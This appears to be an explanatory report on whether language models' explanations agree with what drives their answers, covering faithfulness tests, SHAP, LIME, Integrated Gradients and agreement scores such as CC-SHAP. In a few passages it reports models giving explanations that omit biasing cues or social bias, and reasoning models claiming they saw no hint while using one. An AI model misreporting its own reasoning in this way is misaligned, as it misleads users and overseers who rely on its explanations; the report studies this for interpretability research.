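# Self-consistency between language model answers and their explanations, and whether preference optimisation can improve it

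## What it means for an answer and its explanation to agree

In research on how language models explain themselves, self-consistency is the agreement between what drives a model's answer and what drives its explanation of that answer. A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When asked why it gave an answer, it will produce a reason, usually a fluent one, that may have little to do with how it reached the answer. This is a problem for oversight and for anyone who cannot check the answer independently. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) suggest in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that people could scan explanations for signs of racial bias or deception, but only if the explanations accurately reflect how the model works.

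Researchers have tried to measure and increase this agreement. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) collected over 85,000 answers with about 428,000 explanations, then trained models on the results with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes a model favour the better of two texts. Such work first has to define what an explanation should agree with, and researchers disagree about this.

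### Two prompts, two outputs

Admoni and colleagues first give the model a multiple-choice question with lettered options and tell it to reply with only the most plausible option. They then send a second prompt that repeats the question and options, adds the model's answer, and ends with "Why did you make that choice? Explain briefly." They also tell the model to use only information from the question and options in its explanation. The model's reply is a post-hoc explanation, meaning one that it produces after the answer.

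The second prompt carries over only the text of the answer from the first step. If somebody typed in a different option, the model would receive a prompt of exactly the same form, and would presumably explain that option instead. So the explanation is a fresh act of text generation and not a readout of a stored record. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the log-probability of a whole output is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities for the tokens that actually appear:

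$$\log P(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(y_t\mid \mathbf{x},y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the input and $\mathbf{y}$ is the output, which is $n$ tokens long. The answer and the explanation each have their own such sum, and a word in the question may greatly affect the answer's sum while barely affecting the explanation's.

We can expect the answer and its explanation to draw on some of the same information, since the same network processes the same question twice, but nothing in the procedure enforces this. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) raised the same worry about models trained jointly on correct answers and human-written explanations. A large enough network could learn to do both tasks well without drawing on shared information.

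Admoni and colleagues illustrate a mismatch with a prompt that contains the words "NLP" (natural language processing) and "best". The model's answer depends heavily on "NLP". An explanation that also depends heavily on "NLP" counts as consistent, while one that depends on "best" counts as inconsistent, however sensible it may sound. Here "depends" refers to a word's influence on the generation of the explanation, which can be strong or weak whether or not the explanation repeats the word.

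### Faithfulness, plausibility and self-consistency

Most of the field takes its vocabulary from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the answer. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a human reader. An explanation can have either property without the other. Their example is a text generator trained on human-written explanations. The training pushes it towards text that people find convincing, but does not guarantee that the text is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

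It is less clear whether plausibility and faithfulness diverge in practice. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the demand for user-friendly explanations may come at the expense of faithful ones. However, *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between plausibility, as scored by GPT-4o, and a faithfulness score based on activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run of a model into another. The sample was small, and the paper urges caution.

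Self-consistency is the narrower notion of whether the answer and the explanation fit each other. Admoni and colleagues make this concrete by asking whether the explanation relies on the same input evidence as the answer.

The term "self-consistency" already had another meaning, which this report does not use. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) uses it for a method of getting better answers. The method samples many chains of thought (the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers) for the same question and keeps the most common final answer. The idea is that sound reasoning tends to lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. This majority vote compares answers with each other but does not check whether any explanation matches the answer it accompanies.

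### Tests that edit the input

The true reasons behind a model's answer are usually unknown, so it is hard to tell whether an explanation reports them. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by inserting a word into the input and looking for cases where the insertion changes the model's prediction. In those cases, the new explanation should mention the word. If it does not, the explanation is counted as unfaithful.

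One of their examples comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. The premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument with a symphony, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model predicts "neutral", and its explanation is that not all men are tall. Adding "blue" before "suit" changes the prediction to "contradiction", which is reasonable. But the explanation is now that a man is not a tall person, and it does not mention the colour.

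Atanasova and colleagues ran this test on versions of T5, a fairly small language model, trained to give explanations on three datasets. For the worst-scoring model on each dataset, they found an insertion that changed the prediction and went unmentioned for 37% of test items in natural language inference, 52% in a task of spotting the sentence that defies common sense, and 59% in commonsense question answering. They warn against reading these figures as overall rates of unfaithfulness, because the figures depend on how good the search for insertions is, and because an inserted word might work indirectly, by shifting the model's reliance onto other words already in the input. In a companion test, they build a new input from the reasons in the explanation and check whether the model still makes the same prediction. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025)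 also uses the insertion test, with 20 machine-written insertions per item. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) tests whole concepts instead of single words, using a second language model to alter them and produce realistic variants of a question. It reports explanations that leave out the influence of social bias on the answer.

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes a test in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) added biasing cues to the prompt, such as a remark that the suggested answer is (A) or a series of worked examples in which the answer is always (A). If the cue changed the model's answer and the chain of thought did not mention it, the explanation failed the test. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites later work that found the same result in dedicated reasoning models, some of which wrote that they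 saw no hint in the question while demonstrably using one. Parcalabescu and Frank object that we should not expect a model to mention a cue that it does not recognise as one. That is a fair reason not to blame the model, but perhaps a weaker reason to call the explanation faithful, since a reader who relies on it is misled either way.

Siegel and colleagues found two faults in the insertion test. It treats influence as all or nothing. An insertion that moves the probability of a label from 49% to 51% may count as decisive, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% counts for nothing. The test also has a loophole, because a model that copies its whole input into every explanation will never omit the inserted word, and so will score perfectly. Their remedy is to measure how far the insertion shifts all the model's label probabilities, using the total variation distance

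$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{x}|P(x)-Q(x)|$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities before and after the insertion. They then correlate this distance, over many examples, with whether the explanation mentions the word. A high score requires explanations to mention influential words and to leave uninfluential ones out.

In one of their examples, four horses pull a carriage and the hypothesis is that the horses are scrawny. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, gives "neutral" a probability of 75%. When the horses become "joyous" horses, "neutral" drops to about 5% and "contradiction" rises from 24% to 94%, a distance of 0.70. The explanation duly mentions that the horses are joyous. (Whether joy rules out being scrawny is another matter, and the test takes no interest in it.)

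The correction can change which explanations look more faithful. When Llama 2 70B explained its answers after giving them, the original insertion test made its explanations look most faithful on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, with a failure rate of 24% against 29% for natural language inference. By the correlation, they looked less faithful on ECQA (0.08) than on inference (0.41). Siegel and colleagues point out that the ECQA explanations often mention inserted words whether or not those words mattered, and suggest that this is because the explanations repeat large parts of the question.

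All these tests depend on what an explanation mentions. Wiegreffe and colleagues had earlier tried something closer to the "NLP" and "best" illustration, testing whether the same input tokens matter for the label and for the rationale (their word for the explanation). They used gradients, which indicate how much a tiny change to a token would alter the model's output, to find the tokens that mattered most for the label. They hid the top 10, 20 or 30% of these, retrained the model, and checked whether this harmed its rationales more than hiding random tokens did. They also did the reverse, hiding the tokens that mattered for the rationale and measuring the accuracy of the labels. T5 passed both tests on each dataset. Wu and Mooney had used the same idea in 2019 to train the explanation module of a system that answers questions about images, but Parcalabescu and Frank credit Wiegreffe and colleagues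 with the first study of this kind.

The test was lenient, since a result notably different from random in one direction was enough to establish agreement in that direction. Parcalabescu and Frank criticise its loosely defined thresholds. Wiegreffe and colleagues presented it as a sanity check for a property that faithful explanations need but that does not guarantee faithfulness.

### Do the tests measure faithfulness?

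Parcalabescu and Frank argue that existing tests of faithfulness all measure self-consistency instead. If a faithful explanation is one that reflects the process behind a prediction, a test of faithfulness has to compare the explanation with that process, but the existing tests compare outputs with other outputs. A model might pass them while producing its answers and its explanations by quite different internal routes, perhaps without even sharing parameters between them. It could also use the same parameters for both and still contradict itself. Parcalabescu and Frank compare the tests to a policeman who questions a suspect for hours, where consistent replies may only mean that he has not yet asked the right question. A test of a model's inner workings would be more like a lie detector, which picks up signs that are harder to suppress. Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares the influence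 of each input token on the answer and on the explanation. In their view, it comes closer to the inner workings but still measures self-consistency.

They support this by running the tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The results vary widely between tests. For Llama 2 7B on natural language inference, the share of explanations that pass ranges from 1% under biasing cues to 65% under word insertion. Some of this spread is to be expected, because the cue test applies to reasoning before the answer and the insertion test to explanations after it, and the two need not be equally faithful. GPT-2, a much weaker model, is a more telling case. On the same task it scores 100% under biasing cues and 0% on tests that cut short or corrupt its chain of thought. GPT-2 hardly reacts to edits of any kind, and an unchanged answer counts in its favour when the edit is a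 biasing cue but against it when the edit is a mistake in the reasoning. It is hard to see how these scores could measure the faithfulness of GPT-2's explanations.

Siegel and colleagues reply that "faithfulness" is still the right word. If changing the input changes the model's output probabilities, its reasoning process depends, in that context, on what we changed, and we can check whether the explanation reflects this dependence. They also doubt that looking inside a model is as reliable as the lie-detector comparison implies. They cite Contrast Consistent Search, a 2022 method that used internal activations to detect when a model gives an answer it "knows" to be untrue. Later work found that the method often picked up features unrelated to knowledge. A robust measure may therefore need both tests that change the input and tests that examine the model's internals.

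The two sides share a definition of faithfulness but seem to disagree about how much of a "reasoning process" one can learn from the outside. Siegel and colleagues are surely right that an edit which changes the prediction reveals a real dependence. But it reveals only that one, and it doesn't show how the explanation came to mention the word. "Joyous" might appear in an explanation simply because it is an odd word for a horse. We therefore learn more from a failed test than from a passed one. If an explanation omits a word that changed the answer, it has left something out (subject to the worry about indirect effects), but it may mention such a word for many reasons.

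*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, in which researchers rely on proxies that can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. Admoni and colleagues follow Parcalabescu and Frank's terminology and claim to measure only self-consistency. They compare the input's influence on the answer with its influence on the explanation, rather than examining what the explanation mentions. This requires scoring every token in the question twice, once for each output.

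## How influence on an output is assigned to input words

A feature attribution method scores each input token by its influence on a model's output, and the scores for one output form its attribution vector. The output may be a three-word answer or several paragraphs of explanation, and it isn't obvious what "influence" on a whole text means. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists this as one of the open difficulties with language models, because they produce sequences while attribution methods explain a single number.

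### One number for a whole text

Admoni and colleagues reduce each output to its total log-probability, the sum over output tokens given in the previous section, which they call the sequence log-probability, or $\mathrm{SLP}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})$ for an input $\mathbf{x}$ and an output $\mathbf{y}$. They keep the model's answer or explanation fixed, hide words in the question, and recompute the SLP. If hiding a word lowers the SLP, the word supported the output, and if hiding it raises the SLP, the word counted against it. The procedure is the same for a one-line answer and for an explanation at the study's limit of 400 tokens, so the two attribution vectors at least measure the same kind of thing.

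This sum is a common choice of target. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the software library that Admoni and colleagues used, which takes the same sum as its target whenever the user supplies a text.

Every output token adds a term of zero or less to the SLP, so long texts have much lower SLPs than short ones, and their SLPs can also change much more when the question changes. Words like "the" count towards the sum in the same way as content words. The model also scores each token given the output tokens before it, which stay fixed when the question changes. If an explanation begins by saying that wind fills sails, a later mention of wind may be easy to predict even with the word "wind" hidden in the question. The SLP will therefore miss some of the influence that a question word had through the explanation's earlier sentences.

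### Shapley values and SHAP

The simplest attribution method is to hide one word at a time and record how far the SLP falls. This method fails when words are redundant. If a question contains both "boat" and "sailing", and either is enough to produce the answer, hiding just one leaves the SLP unchanged. Both words therefore score zero, even though the model needs at least one of them to produce the answer.

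Shapley values avoid this by testing each word in the company of every possible selection of the others. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among players. Let $N$ be the set of $M$ words in the question, and let $v(S)$ be the SLP when only the words in $S$ are visible. The Shapley value of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

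If the words are revealed one at a time, the SLP changes by some amount when word $i$ appears. The fraction weights these changes so that the Shapley value is their average over all possible orders.

As an example, we hide only the words "NLP" and "best" in the prompt from the previous section. The values below are invented.

| Words visible | SLP of the answer |
|---|---|
| neither | −5.0 |
| "NLP" only | −2.0 |
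| "best" only | −4.0 |
| both | −0.5 |

If "NLP" appears first, it raises the SLP by 3, and "best" then adds 1.5. If "best" appears first, it adds 1, and "NLP" then adds 3.5. Averaging over the two orders gives "NLP" a value of (3 + 3.5)/2 = 3.25 and "best" a value of (1.5 + 1)/2 = 1.25.

Shapley values have four properties that no other way of dividing the credit has together:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole change in the SLP. In the example, 3.25 + 1.25 = 4.5, which is the distance from −5 to −0.5.
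- Symmetry: two words that make the same difference in every company receive the same value. "Boat" and "sailing" would share their credit equally.
- Dummy: a word that never changes the SLP receives zero.
- Additivity: if the quantity being explained is a sum, its Shapley values are the sums of the values for its parts. Since the SLP adds up the log-probabilities of the output tokens, a question word's value for a whole explanation is the total of its values for each token in it.

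Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved a similar uniqueness result from a slightly different list of properties, for all methods that explain a prediction as a sum of effects. They named the resulting measure SHAP. Most models cannot take an input with missing features, so SHAP also has to define the output when a word is missing. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the visible features. This is hard to compute, so they allow two simplifying assumptions, that the features are independent and that the model is linear. Under both assumptions, one can replace each missing feature with a reference value. But words in a sentence are not independent, and language models are far from linear.

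The guarantees also assume that the same input always gives the same result. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) examine in *llmSHAP* which guarantees still hold when a language model's output is random. The SLP largely avoids this problem because the model scores a fixed text instead of sampling a new one.

The greater obstacle is the amount of computation, because $M$ words have $2^M$ possible selections, which is more than a thousand trillion for a 50-word question. One can instead average over a random sample of orders, but each order still requires about one scoring per word.

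### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) replaces this exhaustive accounting with a regression. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) as a way to explain any classifier without looking inside it. For a language model, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a random set of tokens in the question and replace them with a placeholder. Record the choice as a list $\mathbf{z}$, with 1 for each token kept and 0 for each token hidden.
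2. Compute the SLP of the original output given this damaged question.
3. Repeat many times.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the SLP from $\mathbf{z}$.

The fit minimises

$$\sum_{\mathbf{z}}\pi(\mathbf{z})\Bigl[\mathrm{SLP}(\mathbf{x}_{\mathbf{z}},\mathbf{y})-w_0-\sum_{i=1}^{M}w_i z_i\Bigr]^2$$

where $\mathbf{x}_{\mathbf{z}}$ is the damaged question and $w_i$ is the attribution of token $i$. The weight $\pi(\mathbf{z})$ is larger for versions closer to the original, because the aim is to describe how the model behaves near the actual question. Ribeiro and colleagues use $\pi=\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance from the original and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. They warn that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, no linear fit may describe it faithfully.

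LIME's attributions depend on the choice of weights. If all four rows of the table above count equally, LIME gives "NLP" 3.25 and "best" 1.25, the same as the Shapley values. If the full prompt instead has a weight of 1, the two prompts with one word visible have 0.5 each, and the prompt with neither has 0.1, the attributions become 3.4 and 1.4. These add up to 4.8, but the SLP changed by only 4.5, so the attributions no longer satisfy efficiency.

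Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights bring the Shapley values back. A version with $k$ of its $M$ words visible needs the weight

$$\pi=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

This weight is infinite for the full and empty versions, so the fit must pass exactly through both. In the example, the fit returns 3.25 and 1.25. The method, called Kernel SHAP, is LIME with this weighting and no penalty for complexity. It takes fewer scorings than sampling random orders to reach similar accuracy.

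### Layer Integrated Gradients

Someone who has the model's weights can use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, instead of hiding words. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows that the gradient at the input alone can miss an input's influence. Its example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ would get no credit, although the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0.

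Integrated Gradients addresses this problem by averaging the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input, which stands for "no information", to the real input. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance travelled, 2, gives the correct credit of 1.

Words do not come in degrees, so there is no path from one token to another. A language model, however, begins by turning each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and one can move smoothly between embeddings. Layer Integrated Gradients (LIG) therefore works at the embedding layer. If token $i$ has the embedding $\mathbf{e}_i$ with $d$ dimensions, and its baseline is $\mathbf{e}'_i$, its attribution over $m$ steps is

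$$\phi_i=\sum_{k=1}^{d}(e_{ik}-e'_{ik})\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m}\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{SLP}}{\partial e_{ik}}\Bigl(\mathbf{e}'+\tfrac{s}{m}(\mathbf{e}-\mathbf{e}')\Bigr)$$

The inner sum averages the gradient along the path, and the outer sum combines the embedding's dimensions into one number for the token. With enough steps, the attributions add up to the SLP of the real input minus that of the baseline. This property, called completeness, is the counterpart of efficiency and makes it easy to check the arithmetic.

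Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the correct total, but they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly non-linear. In the example above, the formula gives 0.96 with 25 steps, where the true value is 1. The error may be larger for a large language model, which is much less regular than that function.

LIG can disagree with Shapley values even when both are computed exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight path from baseline to input, $x_1$ is the smaller number, so only $x_1$ affects the output and Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit. Shapley values instead average over both orders of changing the variables one at a time from baseline to input. In either order, the first change leaves the minimum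 at 0 and the second raises it to 1, so each variable gets half the credit. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". It is therefore unsurprising that LIME and LIG often disagree about which of several explanations best fits an answer.

### What the central study ran, and what it cost

Admoni and colleagues applied LIME and LIG to two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. For LIME, they scored 500 versions of the question per output, replacing some tokens in each with a padding token (a filler normally used only to make texts the same length). For LIG, they used 25 steps. Each question needed six attribution runs, one for the answer and one for each of five explanations, so LIME required 3,000 scorings per question.

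Some tokens always stay visible and receive no attribution score. These are the markers for the beginning of the text, the start and end of each message header and the end of a turn, along with some formatting symbols. The model therefore still sees text laid out as a chat, with gaps in it. The paper is inconsistent about punctuation. The main text gives it as an example of what was excluded, but according to a note on the detailed list in the appendix, punctuation and common words such as "the" were kept in the attributions. If the note is right, part of every attribution vector describes the influence of commas and articles.

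SHAP was too slow for a study of this size. Admoni and colleagues say CC-SHAP, an earlier consistency measure based on SHAP, takes more than four minutes per example. If each of their 428,000 explanations took four minutes, one machine would need over three years. They rank LIG between LIME and SHAP in the amount of computation required. This is a little surprising because LIG uses only 25 steps, but each step needs a backward pass through the network, and the software may also repeat all 25 steps for each output token.

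Newer methods may loosen this constraint. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also explains the log-probability of a fixed response. It runs the model once on the real prompt and once with the words of interest replaced by an end-of-sequence marker, then traces the difference back to individual tokens in a single backward pass. The attributions add up exactly to the change in log-probability. Liang, Wu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B, an open model about the size of the larger Llama, with 1,243 examples from 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. On 10 of the 13, it had the best score of seven methods on a test that deletes tokens in order of their attribution and tracks how the response's probability falls. The other six methods did not include LIME, SHAP or Integrated Gradients, so we can't say how its scores would compare with those in the central study. But it needs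 only three passes per output, compared with LIME's 500, which is a good reason to try it in a repeat of that study.

### Text that nobody would write

All these methods estimate what the model would have done without a given word by running it on inputs unlike anything people write. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the mild example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad". A long multiple-choice question with half its tokens replaced by padding is much stranger. When the SLP falls on such an input, it may be because a particular word is missing or because the model can't interpret the prompt. *Noiser* (2025) argues that even minor changes to tokens or embeddings can have this effect, and keeps its own changes small enough to preserve the model's prediction.

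Mihaila and colleagues tried to improve LIME by having another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, replace the removed words with fluent text. They tested this version on 150 sentences, using classifiers built on BERT, a small language model from 2018, and compared the attributions with words that human annotators had marked as important. They scored the match by ROC-AUC, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Their version beat ordinary LIME by 34% on film reviews, 87% on hate speech and 135% on ungrammatical sentences. It scored 0.681 on the film reviews, which implies that ordinary LIME scored about 0.51, barely better than chance.

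This is a weaker criticism than it seems, because agreement with human annotators is evidence of plausibility, and a classifier may have relied on words that no annotator would choose. Fluent replacements also change what is measured. Replacing "bad" with "great" measures the difference between two words, whereas replacing it with a gap attempts to measure the effect of having the word at all. Miglani and colleagues recommend replacements that keep the text natural, such as one city for another, but a city's name may matter a lot compared with a gap and hardly at all compared with another city.

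Every attribution is relative to a baseline, and for models like Llama there is no obviously right one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to fill in masked tokens, for which the mask has a learned meaning of "no information at this position". Models that write from left to right have no such token, and their training does not give that meaning to padding or an embedding of all zeros. This problem applies to the LIME scores in the central study, perhaps more strongly, because Admoni and colleagues had to set a new padding token by hand.

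LIG has the same difficulty. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero baseline for text. They concede that it is not a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, which makes zero a natural limit of unimportance. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four options (zeros, the mask token, the padding token and the average embedding) and warns that attributions are reliable only if the choice is suitable. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) adds that the straight-line path from the baseline fits the space of word embeddings poorly, since most points along it do not correspond to any word.

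### Noise

LIME samples random versions of the question, so two runs on the same output will give somewhat different attributions. The size of the difference depends on the number of samples and the length of the text. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) applied LIME to a classifier of pathology reports up to 3,000 tokens long. With the default of 5,000 samples, the explanations changed from run to run, and about 50,000 were needed to make them repeatable. For the longest reports, that is an increase from fewer than 2 samples per token to about 17. Five hundred samples for a question of 60 tokens would be about 8 per token, which is between those two figures. The comparison is rough, because the classifier was not a large language model and an SLP may be noisier or smoother than the classifier's output.

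This kind of noise matters more when a measure depends on the order of the tokens, as the central study's main measure does. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) examines attacks that make small edits to a text to change its LIME explanation. When the researchers measured the change with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of two lists, nearly every attack appeared to succeed because LIME's explanations varied so much even without an attack. Spearman rank correlation, which Admoni and colleagues use, did better but was also too sensitive at the stricter settings. If sampling noise changes the order of the attributions for both an answer and its explanation, the two will generally seem to agree less than they really do.

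Direct evidence on large language models is thin. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) reports ten repeated runs, each with 64 altered versions of a prompt, on three models. The token scores for GPT-3.5 barely varied, with a standard deviation of 0.0046. Those for Claude 2.1 varied more, and those for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 varied most. But the runs all used the prompt "What is the meaning of life?", which has far fewer words to rank than an exam question. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's problems, adds that when explanations vary, a user can't tell whether the cause is the sampling, the data or the model.

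LIG involves no random sampling, so repeating it on the same model and text should give practically the same result. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) found Integrated Gradients the most stable and reliable of the three methods it compared, and found that SHAP needed a lot of computation and was sensitive to how the input was represented. It favoured Integrated Gradients partly because the scores matched the words that carried sentiment, which is again a judgement of plausibility. A repeatable method can still be wrong, since an unsuitable baseline or too few steps will produce the same error every time.

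### Words that share credit

Words often carry overlapping information, which distorts attributions even without noise. Suppose "boat" and "sailing" together raise an answer's SLP by 4, and either alone would do the same. Shapley values give each word 2. A third, unrelated word that raises the SLP by 3 will then rank above both, although the idea of sailing had a larger effect. The calculation is correct, but a ranking of single tokens doesn't show that two of them contributed the same information.

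Tokenisation complicates attribution because it can split one word into pieces that mean little alone. Miglani and colleagues note that a tokeniser may break "spending" into "sp" and "ending", and that hiding only "Palm" in "Palm Coast, FL" leaves the name of a Florida city that doesn't exist. Their library lets users group such tokens and score them together. Someone has to decide which tokens belong together, which is easy for one prompt but laborious for tens of thousands.

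*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. To illustrate this for text, the paper uses ten copies of DistilBERT, a small language model, each with slight random changes to the weights that control attention, the mechanism by which tokens draw on one another. It ranks the tokens of ten sentences by the attention they receive in each copy. Of 59 pairs of neighbouring tokens, 88% changed places in more than a tenth of the copies, and the average Spearman correlation between the copies' rankings was 0.637. Attention differs from SHAP and LIME, and according to the paper the theorem does not carry over to attention without new definitions, so this result is at most a hint of how SHAP or LIME rankings would behave. Fine-tuning also produces a slightly altered copy of a model, and that alone might reshuffle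 the rankings somewhat.

### Access to the model

LIG needs the model's weights because it computes gradients inside the network. LIME and SHAP treat the model as a black box, but they still need the log-probability of a chosen text after each change to the question. Companies that offer closed models often withhold both. For a multiple-choice answer, researchers could estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting how often each option comes up, but this won't work for an explanation because a model would practically never write the same 400 tokens twice. They can therefore measure this kind of self-consistency only on models that expose their probabilities, which in practice are mostly those with open weights.

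## Scoring the agreement between answer and explanation

The attribution vectors for the answer and the explanation cover the same question tokens in the same order, so one can compare them directly and express their agreement as a single number. The usual measures for comparing vectors can rank two explanations differently by how well they fit the same answer, so the central study had to choose among these measures.

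### CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank built CC-SHAP on Shapley values. SHAP can credit the question tokens separately for each token of the output. Let $\phi_j^t$ be the Shapley value of question token $j$ for output token $t$. CC-SHAP divides it by the combined size of all $N$ values for the same output token:

$$r_j^t=\frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\phi_i^t|}$$

The denominator ignores signs but the numerator keeps its own, so a question token that made the output token less likely has a negative ratio. CC-SHAP then averages the ratios over all $T$ output tokens:

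$$c_j=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_j^t$$

These two steps produce a vector $\mathbf{a}$ for the answer and a vector $\mathbf{e}$ for the explanation. CC-SHAP leaves out the words that merely ask for the explanation, since they play no part in the answer. The score is one minus the cosine distance between $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{e}$. Cosine distance is itself one minus cosine similarity, so the score is simply the cosine similarity:

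$$\text{CC-SHAP}=\frac{\sum_j a_j e_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}$$

The score is 1 if the question tokens have the same relative influence on the answer and the explanation, and about 0 if the two patterns of influence are unrelated. It is negative if tokens that supported the answer tend to count against the explanation.

In an earlier version of Parcalabescu and Frank's paper, the formula for the average uses absolute values, $|r_j^t|$. This formula can't have produced the reported scores, because many of them are negative and two vectors without negative entries cannot have a negative cosine. The later version drops the absolute values, which makes negative scores possible.

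Dividing by the total gives every output token the same weight, however much it depends on the question. Suppose a question contains "wind" and "boat", and an explanation has two tokens. The Shapley values of the two words are (3, 1) for the first token and (0.1, 0.3) for the second. The ratios are (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), so CC-SHAP's average is (0.5, 0.5), and the two words appear equally important. Adding up the raw values instead gives (3.1, 1.3), which makes "wind" more than twice as important as "boat". If the answer's ratios were (0.75, 0.25), the explanation would score 0.89 with CC-SHAP and 0.997 with the raw sums.

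Equal weighting is risky when an output token hardly depends on the question. The token's values are then tiny and perhaps meaningless, but the division scales them up to the same total as every other token's. Parcalabescu and Frank added a check to catch such tokens, which they describe as very rare.

The scores they obtained are low. For explanations given after the answer, the averages range from −0.27 to 0.26 across their models and tasks. CC-SHAP agreed more often with the word-insertion test than with any other test they ran, but the correlation between the two reached 0.1 in only 23 of the 55 combinations of model and task, and was −0.1 or lower in five.

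### Comparing the order of the tokens

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models with Self-Consistent Natural Language Explanations*, the first version of the central study, proposed a measure that ignores the size of the attributions and compares only their order. It is the Spearman rank correlation. Each vector's lowest attribution gets rank 1 and its highest gets rank $m$, where $m$ is the number of tokens. If $d_i$ is the difference between token $i$'s ranks in the two vectors, the score is

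$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{m}d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Identical orders score 1, exactly reversed orders score −1, and unrelated orders score about 0. The ranking uses signed values, so tokens that counted strongly against an output rank at the bottom and those that made little difference rank somewhere in the middle.

Admoni and colleagues also computed cosine similarity, and the two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. The table gives invented attributions for a four-word question.

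| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Cosine | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | | |
| Explanation A | 4 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.8 |
| Explanation B | 10 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.91 | 0.2 |

Cosine similarity multiplies the attributions word by word, so large attributions dominate the score. For explanation B, the products are 80, 4, 4 and 4, which sum to 92. Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors, $\sqrt{85}$ and $\sqrt{121}$, gives 0.91. Word 1 contributes 80 of the 92, so the other three words hardly affect the score. For explanation A, the products are 32, 32, 4 and 1. The score is lower, at $69/85$ or 0.81, because the largest attributions for the answer and the explanation fall on different words.

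Spearman correlation uses only the ranks. The answer's ranks are 4, 3, 2, 1 and explanation A's are 3, 4, 2, 1. Two words differ by one place each, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the score is $1-12/60=0.8$. Explanation B's ranks are 4, 1, 2, 3. Words 2 and 4 differ from the answer's ranking by two places each, so the squared differences add up to 8 and the score is $1-48/60=0.2$.

Neither explanation is clearly more consistent with the answer. Explanation A depends most on word 2, which had only the second-largest influence on the answer. Explanation B depends most on the word that influenced the answer most, but it almost ignores word 2 and relies quite heavily on word 4, which barely affected the answer. Cosine is the better measure if matching the largest influence matters most, and Spearman is better if the whole order matters.

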